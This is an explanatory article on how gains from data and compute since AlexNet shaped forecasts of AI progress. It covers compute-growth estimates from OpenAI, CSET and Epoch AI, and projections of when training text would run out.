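# Scaling-driven optimism in deep learning: how gains from data and compute shaped forecasts of AI progress

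## The breakthroughs of 2012 and the argument built on them

Scaling-driven optimism is the expectation that artificial intelligence will keep improving at roughly its recent pace as long as developers keep training larger systems on more data with more computing power. It grew out of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, and a series of results since 2012 that came sooner than most specialists had forecast. According to Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but some leading researchers, including Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, think it is a dead end.

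### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. The weights are the network's parameters. They start out random, so the network's output is useless until training adjusts them. To train a network to label photographs, developers feed it an image whose correct label they know and measure how far off its answer is. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction. The process repeats for each image in the dataset (the whole collection of examples), usually many times over.

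A network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, a failure called overfitting. Researchers therefore test the network on held-out data, which is not used in training. The network's average error on that data is its loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which research groups can compare their models.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It rises with the size of the network and the number of examples that pass through it. Training a larger network on a larger dataset therefore takes more compute, which is partly why the separate contributions of data and compute are hard to tell apart.

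### The ImageNet contest

In the late 2000s, academic researchers began to build ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs sorted under English nouns. It held about 14 million images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories. The 2010 contest had 1,461,406 images, while that year's PASCAL VOC, the older contest it was modelled on, had 19,737 images in 20 categories. A small team could not label that many pictures, so the organisers paid crowds of online workers to do it. Entrants received labelled training images and unlabelled test images, and a server scored their answers.

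The usual score was the top-5 error, the percentage of test images for which the correct label is missing from the program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, won the 2012 contest with a neural network now generally known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, their 2012 paper, also gives results on the 2010 contest images, which show how abrupt the change was. The 2010 winner had an error of 28.2%, and two years of work on the older methods had brought the best published figure down to 25.7%. AlexNet's error on the same images was 17.0%.

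AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), with about 90 passes through 1.2 million images. GPUs were designed for video games, but they are also good at doing many multiplications at once. Each of the two had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team split the network across both.

The winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and averaging five lowered it to 16.4%. Adding two networks that had first been trained on all 15 million images then in ImageNet lowered it by about another point.

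Computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a year or two. When the Toronto team republished *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* in 2017 with a new prologue and epilogue, they reported that the error had fallen by another factor of three by 2015, bringing it quite close to human performance on still images.

### What the result owed to data and compute

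Most of the ideas in the 2012 network were old. Researchers had studied layered networks and backpropagation intensively in the 1980s but had failed to train networks with many layers, and many had concluded that it was too difficult. In their 2017 prologue, the Toronto researchers called that conclusion a mistake and wrote that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". Their epilogue described the ImageNet dataset as the essential missing ingredient. The original paper had already predicted that results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

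The experiments in that paper give the forecast some support. A version with half as many filters in each of its image-processing layers did 1.2 points worse on top-5 error. But the team had changed more than the network's size. They used a simpler function inside each unit, which let a network learn six times faster on a small test problem. They also randomly switched off half the units in two layers at each training step (a technique called dropout) and multiplied the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Without these last two measures, the network overfitted badly. Depth mattered too. Removing any one of the middle layers raised top-1 error (the share of images for which the single best guess is wrong) by about 2 points, although each held no more than 1% of the parameters.

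The contest also gave every entrant the same training images, so the dataset cannot by itself explain the gap between the winner and the runner-up. The Toronto team's method could use a million images and a week of GPU time to lower error in a way the runner-up's could not. Error later fell further without any growth in the standard training set. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that five years after AlexNet, researchers had more powerful GPUs and far deeper networks but were still training on the same million or so images.

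### From one contest to a general view

The belief in data is older than AlexNet. Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), took the title of *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* from an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had wondered why simple formulas explain so much of physics. They thought such formulas would never explain human language as well. In a post of the same name announcing the article, Pereira (2009) wrote that researchers should stop trying to write elegant theories and "embrace complexity" with the help of data. The evidence came from speech recognition and machine translation, where statistical programs given a great many examples had done well.

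Their recipe differed from what won in 2012, though. Van Gael (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a reader's post of the same month, quotes the advice to learn from unlabelled data, because there is so much more of it, and to keep all of the data in the model rather than boil it down to a set of parameters. AlexNet learned from labelled pictures and boiled them down to 60 million parameters. The article was right about the value of data and said little that would have pointed a reader towards large neural networks. (Language models, which learn by predicting ordinary text, later took up the part about unlabelled data.)

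Sun and colleagues, also mostly at Google, tested the belief directly. They used an internal collection of 300 million images, to which software had assigned 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. About 20% of the labels were wrong. The team trained a 101-layer network on these images for two months on 50 GPUs, then retrained it on standard tasks. The table compares their top-5 errors on the 1,000-category contest task with the Toronto team's.

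| System | Training images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up, 2012 | contest set | 26.2% |
| AlexNet, one network | 1.2 million | 18.2% |
| AlexNet with one more layer | 15 million, then 1.2 million | 16.6% |
| 101-layer network, 2017 | 1.2 million | 6.1% |
| 101-layer network, 2017 | 300 million, then 1.2 million | 5.3% |

The comparison is a little rough because the two teams cropped the test images differently. Better networks and more compute cut the error by about 12 points between the second row and the fourth, with no change in the data. Using 250 times as many training images then cut it by less than one more point. Little error remained by then, and the extra data helped more on the harder task of finding and outlining every object in a scene, where the standard score rose from 34.3 to 37.4.

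To see how performance depended on the amount of data, the team also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Scores for detecting objects and marking out their exact shapes rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so P ≈ a + b·log₁₀(D), where P is the score, D is the number of images, and a and b are constants that depend on the task. Going from 10 million images to 100 million adds about b points, and so does going from 100 million to a billion, which takes ten times as many new images. Steady progress therefore needs exponential growth in data, because the yearly gain shrinks towards zero if the dataset grows by a constant number of images each year. Sun and colleagues described "modest performance improvements" in return for exponential increases in data.

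Sun and colleagues thought their results understated the value of data, because they had chosen their training settings from experience with a million images and had stopped training early for lack of time. But an earlier group had trained on 100 million Flickr photographs and seen object detection performance level off. Sun and colleagues attributed this mainly to that group's smaller networks, and they showed that a 50-layer network gained less from the 300 million images than a 152-layer one did. If they are right, getting the full benefit of more data requires a larger network.

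The broadest statement of the argument came from Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward). In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claimed that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation had won in the end, by a large margin. He reasoned that the price of computation falls exponentially but looks nearly constant over the few years of a research project, so researchers get ahead by building in what people know about the problem. Over a longer period, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge. He thought two methods, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning, could use more computation without apparent limit.

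Sutton's cases were chess, where deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding; speech recognition, where statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition; computer vision; and Go. Search and learning won in all of these fields, and the essay discusses no fields where they did not. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted that the lesson keeps proving correct but asked how wide a range of problems it suits, and what to do once current methods run into diminishing returns outside that range. Sutton also conceded that modern vision networks keep the notion of convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image. Convolution builds in human knowledge about pictures, and the Toronto team had said in 2012 that their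 model needed plenty of prior knowledge to make up for the data it lacked.

### Go

Go, a board game played with stones on a 19-by-19 grid, has vastly more possible positions than chess, so the exhaustive search that worked for chess was hopeless. From 2006 programs improved by using Monte Carlo tree search, which rates a position by playing many random games from it to the end, but in 2014 they still needed a handicap to beat a top professional. That year Rémi Coulom, who had invented the method, guessed that a win on equal terms was maybe ten years away, but added that he did not like to make predictions. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the machine that beat Kasparov, had said much the same in 2007.

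In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to none, with no handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and combined the two with Monte Carlo search.

According to Business Insider's *A Google AI program just beat a human champion*, the team's paper in *Nature* described the feat as one thought to be at least a decade away. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*, Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, said it came five to ten years earlier than even experts had expected. He had a stake in the comparison, but *Human vs Machine* in CNRS News, from the French national research organisation, gave about the same number. The guess Hsu made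 in 2007, however, was nearly right.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written on the eve of the match with Lee, doubted that AlphaGo was clearly a break in the trend. Earlier Go programs came from small teams with modest hardware, whereas the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs and was developed by more than a dozen leading researchers. The same program's skill also varied widely with hardware alone, and the version on the full cluster won 77% of its games against a version on a single computer. Brundage allowed that the victory might have come a few years early, but thought that anyone who had accounted for the new money and effort should have expected some jump. Constantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, likewise noted that AlphaGo used much more hardware and data than its predecessors. The investment firm ARK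 Invest, by contrast, credited a fundamentally new algorithm with ten years' progress in one. Its chart doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it plots results over time without correcting for the hardware used.

### The argument in four links

Out of these cases came an argument that leads from past gains to future ones. People seldom state it in full. It has four links:

1. **Inputs keep growing.** Developers will go on buying more compute and collecting more data. By a measurement from 2018, which AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* examined, the compute in the largest experiments was doubling every 3.5 months.
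2. **More input lowers error.** The 300-million-image test is an early case. For language models, researchers later fitted formulas called scaling laws, which give loss as a function of model size, data and compute.
3. **Lower error brings abilities.** Loss is an average over a great many small predictions, and nobody wants a lower average for its own sake. The hope is that a model that predicts better will also be able to do things that it could not do before.
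4. **Abilities become useful work.** A program that labels photographs about as well as a person, on a benchmark, still has to earn its place in a hospital or a car. Experts quoted when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui made the same point about the distance between one game and real problems.

The conclusion requires all four links to hold. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance of holding over some period, and treats them as independent, should give the whole chain about a 41% chance. In practice, the links affect one another. Useful work brings in revenue that pays for the next round of inputs, so success at the fourth link supports the first, and disappointment there can undermine it. The second link also depends on the first. As the logarithmic curve shows, if inputs stop growing exponentially, gains slow down even if the relationship between input and error stays the same. A person can accept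 all four links without accepting the scaling hypothesis, a stronger position which adds that making networks and their training larger is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence.

How surprising a result is depends as much on the quality of the prediction as on the result itself. After AlphaGo, many observers could reasonably have expected other achievements sooner, but whether they should have depends on why the win came early. Earlier dates make sense if the win came from a method that would carry over to other problems. If it came mostly from a rich company putting unusual resources into a neglected problem, the lesson is only that forecasts for neglected problems should allow for a sudden rise in spending.

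Forecasts can also change without a new result. In May 2020 OpenAI published the paper on GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, an early and committed believer in scaling, recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the consensus at first was that the paper was disappointing, because such a large increase in size had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. Half a year later, by his account, researchers were saying that they had predicted the result all along and that it followed from simple extrapolation. The benchmark scores had not changed, but people had spent those months looking at text that the model wrote.

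## How fast training compute grew, and what was extrapolated from it

The first link in the argument is that developers will go on putting more into training each year. Compute is the easiest input to measure, and the best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold in all. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold rise. (They first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. AI Impacts keeps a copy of that wording, and much of the early commentary uses the older number.)

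### What OpenAI counted

The post's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers 15 systems. Amodei and Hernandez chose relatively well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

"AI and Compute" counted operations directly when a paper described its network fully. AlexNet needs 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image, and each step counts as two operations. Backpropagation takes about twice as many operations as processing the image, which triples the total. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes through them, training took 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. When a paper gave less detail, the analysis multiplied the number of GPUs by their rated speed and the training time,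 and assumed that the GPUs did useful work a third of the time. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The estimates were meant to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with the 300,000-fold rise in training compute.

The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute in 2017. That is some 320,000 times AlexNet's compute, or 18 doublings in 61 months. These two endpoints alone give a doubling time of about 3.3 months, almost the same as the published figure.

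Better chips explain part of the rise, but Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Most results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight GPUs. Large-scale results over the next two years used 10 to 100, beyond which splitting the training data among more GPUs helped little. In 2016 and 2017, new techniques and specialised chips raised this limit for some applications.

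The chart shows the training runs that used the most compute, but some important research used little. Amodei and Hernandez listed examples, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models. That paper used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute. In a later addendum, OpenAI researchers added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

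OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. The hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so the trend could last several more years if the incentive was strong enough. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further and told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technologies.

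### The bill that the slope implied

Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in total growth within a few years. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(m/T) over m months. Over six years, a 3.4-month doubling time gives a factor of about 2.4 million, a 6-month doubling time gives 4,096, and a two-year doubling time gives 8.

Ryan Carey, in a guest post for AI Impacts two months after OpenAI's post, estimated that the AlphaGo Zero experiment cost about $10 million. At constant prices, six years of 3.4-month doublings would raise that to $24 trillion, more than the US economy produced in a year at the time, while 6-month doublings would raise it to $41 billion. Carey assumed that the price of computation falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, which would reduce the $24 trillion to somewhere between $0.8 trillion and $8 trillion, still an unaffordable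 amount.

Carey estimated how long the trend could continue before experiments became unaffordable. Compute for the largest experiment was growing about tenfold a year and its price was falling much more slowly, so he calculated that the cost of that experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His formula is slightly off. The correct interval is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings his dates forward by a few months.) He supposed that a technology company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, and the US government 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, about the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. The trend would exceed the company's budget after 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government's after 5 or 6. If specialised chips cut the price by a further factor of 1,000, the trend could last another 3 or 4 years. His upper bound was therefore 3.5 to 10 years, though he noted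 that growth could stop much sooner, and he thought Brockman's figure of five years was bold.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise in more detail at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They started from the price of renting Google's chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. At that price GPT-3, which took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, would have cost $1.65 million to train, although they thought $4.6 million was more realistic. If the trend continued, a run at the end of 2021 would use just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. The projected cost of a single run reached that of the US National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) in October 2022, that of finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and the Apollo programme's yearly share of GDP (about $450 billion)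 in October 2024, and it exceeded US GDP by June 2026.

Cheaper computation barely changes the date. Lohn and Musser found that the crossing would move from June to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. They also generously assumed that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year, and concluded that by December 2025 one model would need every one of them for three years. A tenfold error in the number of chips would move this date by only a year, because training compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows tenfold in about 11 months. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and certainly well before 2026.

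This reasoning establishes a latest date by which growth at that particular rate must end, and the date hardly depends on the assumptions. But it doesn't estimate when growth will slow or how fast it will be afterwards, and compute can keep doubling for many more years at a slower rate. Lohn and Musser expected a slowdown, not a halt, but they predicted that progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. They advised the US government to focus on training and attracting researchers, and not on compute alone.

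### Good news or bad news for AI progress

People who accepted the 2018 measurement disagreed about what it meant. Brockman used it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can do, might be near. Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the same data support the opposite reading. If compute had grown much faster than people thought, each doubling had achieved much less than they thought. Under Moore's law, compute would have doubled fewer than 3 times between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. It actually doubled 18 times, so the gain per doubling was about a seventh of what someone assuming Moore's law would have thought. Such fast growth was also harder to sustain. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a level that would disappoint people.

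He thought this ought to be the default reading, because other fields treat fast-rising inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend exponentially more on research for a steady flow of new drugs. He allowed an exception if some threshold amount of compute is nearly enough for human-like abilities, because fast growth would then mean reaching it sooner, even if returns are poor until that point.

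One threshold Carey considered was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, which he put at about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 2018 trend would have reached it in about 3.5 years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so a real system came close in about twice the time the trend implied. That doesn't show whether the threshold was a good one. Carey assumed that the AI's learning algorithm would be as efficient as the brain's, and published estimates of the compute needed for the 18 years run from 200 to 7 × 10¹³ petaflop/s-days, a range too wide to support much of an argument about dates.

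### Why the first slope was too steep

The trend broke almost as soon as OpenAI had published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added recent large experiments to the chart and found less than one doubling in the compute of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required training a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, although it had already broken some years earlier. They did notice that GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the trend line's 20,000 petaflop/s-days, which suggested to them that the slowdown might already have begun.

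Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, explained much of the difference. They gathered 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, about eight times as many as OpenAI had used. To qualify, a system generally needed a paper with over 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on the best previous result, or use in a notable setting. They divided the history into three periods:

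- Before 2010, compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law.
- From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every 6 months for most systems.
- From late 2015, large companies trained a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo. These started two to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the main trend and doubled about every 10 months.

OpenAI's data ended while AlphaGo and its successors were using far more training compute than other systems, which makes a straight line fitted to the data too steep. If the compute used in ordinary training runs doubled every 6 months, it would have grown about 1,150-fold in the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. If AlphaGo Zero also used about 280 times as much compute as an ordinary system of its day, the total increase would be about 320,000-fold, and a line between the two endpoints would give a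 doubling time of 3.3 months. A factor of 280 is well within the gap that Sevilla and colleagues measured between the two groups.

They also reran the comparison on OpenAI's period, using 31 systems from AlexNet to the end of 2017. The doubling time was 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure, and rose to 4.5 months without the seven very large models. Extending the period to 2022 raised it to 5.7 months. The outliers therefore account for part of the error, and the choice of years accounts for at least as much. The 3.7-month estimate was also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months.

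Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in their division of post-2015 models into two groups. They first picked out the very large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice, although moving the threshold changed the doubling times only a little. The 10-month figure rests on 16 models, and they thought the apparent slowdown might be noise. If it was real, they suggested that the causes might have been the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building very large computing clusters, limited budgets, and models that companies had kept secret.

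### Estimates since 2022

Several of the same researchers continued the series at Epoch AI. By May 2024 they had three times as many estimates, and Epoch AI found that the compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, a doubling time of about 6 months. Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out, growth slowed around 2018 to 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI left the two largest AlphaGo models out of that estimate because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them raises the estimated growth rate before 2018 and lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold a year.

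Epoch AI offered a tentative explanation for the slowdown. In the early 2010s, researchers ran small experiments that used much less hardware than was available, so they could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. Training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters, and growth had to wait until those were built.

Epoch AI also checked its rate against models that had already appeared. GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of 4-fold a year from there gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 5-fold gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, falls between them. The 2018 slope from the same start gives 3 × 10²⁶, about 15 times that estimate. This is an easier test than a real forecast, because Epoch AI already knew the outcome when it chose its rate. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have had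 to give a range of 3-fold to 7-fold a year.

GPT-4 is also a fair test of Lohn and Musser's prediction. It came out 14 months after their report and used nearly 70 times GPT-3's compute. Growth in training compute had slowed, as they expected, but companies had not turned away from massive increases in compute.

The newest figures are a little higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. Since 2020, the trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold. The 2018 growth rate would have produced a rise of more than a million-fold in the same time.

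| Source | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 10× |
| Lyzhov | largest runs | 2018–2021 | over 3 years | under 1.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 very large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
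| Epoch AI | frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |

The last row compares language models only with other language models, which somewhat overstates the rate of growth. Language models started well below the game-playing systems, and part of their growth before around 2020 was catching up. Recent estimates are also less certain than older ones, because developers of closed models often publish little about training. Epoch AI labels many of its figures for these models low-precision. It estimated the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores, and estimates made this way cannot serve as independent evidence that compute drives those scores.

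According to Epoch AI, most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending, and a smaller part came from better hardware. The cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These figures cover all of the company's computing, not just training. If the 2018 trend had continued, a single training run would have cost more than the US economy's annual output by 2026.

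Within months, compute growth fell below the rate forecast in 2018, but it stayed exponential, as predicted. Compute for the largest models has grown several-fold a year in the eight years since critics began calculating when it would become unaffordable. Anyone who used the 3.4-month doubling time to predict when a future system would arrive would have been far too early. Extrapolating Lohn and Musser's version of the trend gives about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the largest training run of mid-2025, about a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

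### A projection with an uncertain end date

Forecasters need a way to extend a fast trend without assuming that it will last forever or end on a known date. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues tried one in a 2022 projection for Epoch AI. They assumed that growth would slow to the older pace of Moore's law at an unknown time, the reversion date, and included that uncertainty in their results.

They first estimated two growth rates from the data that Sevilla and colleagues had collected. The fast rate, from systems since 2010, corresponds to a doubling time of about 6 months, and the slow rate to about 20 months.

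Besiroglu and colleagues then estimated how long the fast rate could last, using Carey's method with the newer, gentler slope. If the price of computation falls tenfold every 12 years, developers can afford the fast rate for about 8 more years. If it falls tenfold every 7 years and specialised chips help a little, they can afford it for about 12 years, and if it falls tenfold every 4 years and specialised chips are better, for about 18. The researchers turned these scenarios into probability distributions and mixed them with weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, which they described as best guesses.

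The change from fast to slow is gradual. For a reversion date R, the weight on the fast rate in year t is

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

and the growth rate is g(t) = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1−w). The weight starts at 1 in 2022 and falls to about 0.61 at the reversion date. (They describe it as one half there, which does not match the formula.) If R is 2030, the doubling time is about 7 months in 2026, 10 months in 2030 and 18 months in 2040.

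Finally, they simulated 10,000 paths. Each path used a randomly drawn reversion date and both growth rates re-estimated from a random resample of the data. On the median path, the largest training run used about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 5 × 10²⁸ in 2030. The range for 2030 was much wider on the low side, from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹, because an early reversion date removes many doublings. They compared these paths with Ajeya Cotra's estimates of how much compute might be enough to train an AI that transforms the economy. The projected runs reached her median estimate, about 10³⁴ FLOP, in 2046, with a range from 2039 to 2060. They left out improvements in algorithms and called the results projections rather than predictions.

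The 2025 projection was too low. The upper end of its range was 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI's Grok 3 passed 10²⁶ in February 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and later that year Grok 4 used more than three times the upper end, which is already about the bottom of the range for 2030. Chips have also improved faster than Besiroglu and colleagues thought most likely. Since 2023, performance per dollar has risen 49% a year, a rate that gives a tenfold increase in about 6 years. The scenario they gave a 75% weight assumed 12 years.

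The simulation could hardly have produced a higher figure, because every path began near the average growth rate for 2010 to 2022 and could only slow down from there. It allowed for uncertainty about when fast growth would end, but very little about how fast that growth was. Since 2020, training compute has grown closer to 5-fold a year than to the 4-fold the paths started from, and over three years that difference alone compounds to about a factor of two.

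## Forecasts that data, power or money would run out

Lohn and Musser worked out when a single training run would cost more than the US economy produces. Most forecasts of a limit have the same form. The forecaster estimates the stock of some input, extrapolates how fast developers are using it, and finds the date when the two lines cross. If the stock is S and use is D, and they grow each year by factors of s and d, the lines cross after

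T = ln(S/D) / ln(d/s) years.

The date depends on the stock only through its logarithm, so even a tenfold error in S usually moves it by just a few years. The date is less dependable than this suggests, because the formula assumes that the forecaster knows what belongs to the stock and that developers will keep using the input in the same way.

### Training text

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, applied this method at Epoch AI to the text that language models learn from. The largest dataset then held about 2 trillion words, and dataset sizes had been doubling about every 16 months (about 70% growth a year). The internet held somewhere between 70 trillion and 70 quadrillion words, but developers preferred text that had passed some test of quality, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web pages that many readers had recommended. The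 researchers estimated that 9 trillion words of this better text existed (90% interval 4.6 to 17 trillion) and assumed the amount would grow by 4–5% a year, in line with the world economy.

With these numbers, the formula gives ln(4.5)/ln(1.62), or about 3.1 years from October 2022, which is the end of 2025. The researchers' own simulations gave a median of mid-2024. A second set of simulations, based on how much text the projected growth in compute would require, gave a median of early 2024. The researchers concluded that high-quality text would almost surely run out before 2027 if the trends continued. For text of any quality, the two sets of simulations gave medians of 2032 and 2040.

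The forecast's weak point was its figure of 9 trillion words. Villalobos and colleagues had estimated that digital books, papers and public code contained between 1.5 and 7 trillion words. Because this material made up 30–50% of developers' datasets, they divided the total by that share. The amount of web text they counted therefore depended on the supply of books, papers and code, regardless of how much web text existed.

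In 2023 other researchers found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than the curated collections, which raised the estimate of the stock about fivefold. Another group found that a model can go through the same text several times without much loss of quality, which raised the estimate by a further two to five times. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average 0.8 of an English word), up from about 10 trillion. This thirtyfold increase moved the median date back about four years, from 2024 to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The 2022 paper had listed better ways of extracting good text from poor sources as one of the developments that could upset its forecast.

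Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, repeated the old forecast in 2024. That same week, Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that Epoch AI was already revising it. The worry continued despite the revision. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2024) that there was "a serious bottleneck here", and Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet, later gave the same reason for expecting pretraining to end.

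The date also depends on how developers train their models. For a given amount of compute, the best balance is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Many developers instead "overtrain", using more text and a smaller model, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of 10. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining would use up the stock of text by 2027 at a factor of 5, and by 2025 at a factor of 100. Developers can also enlarge the model without adding text, which would give gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before the gains levelled off.

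By 2026 the period in which text was forecast to run out had begun. The 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a balanced training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Because the text required grows with the square root of compute, Grok 4 would have needed about a tenth of the stock if all its compute had gone into balanced pretraining. If compute grew 5-fold a year, the largest runs would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by about the middle of 2028, so the revised median is still plausible, though nobody outside the companies can check it directly.

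Developers also have sources other than public human text. Private messages and closed social media platforms might bring the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this extra text would give developers only another year and a half before the data ran out, and using it would be a grave breach of privacy. Synthetic data, which AI models write themselves, has no fixed stock. It works best where a program can check the answer, for example by running code against tests, because a developer can then generate many solutions and keep the correct ones. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check as its reward, so it needs problems and a way of marking them more than additional text. By 2024, researchers had shown reliable gains from synthetic data only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Training too heavily on a model's own output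 can also make later models worse, an effect called model collapse.

### The compute that lower error would need

Other forecasters have estimated what inputs a given result would require. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, searched 1,058 papers for the compute used to achieve published results on five tasks. Many papers didn't report it, so for most tasks the researchers multiplied the number of processors by their speed and running time.

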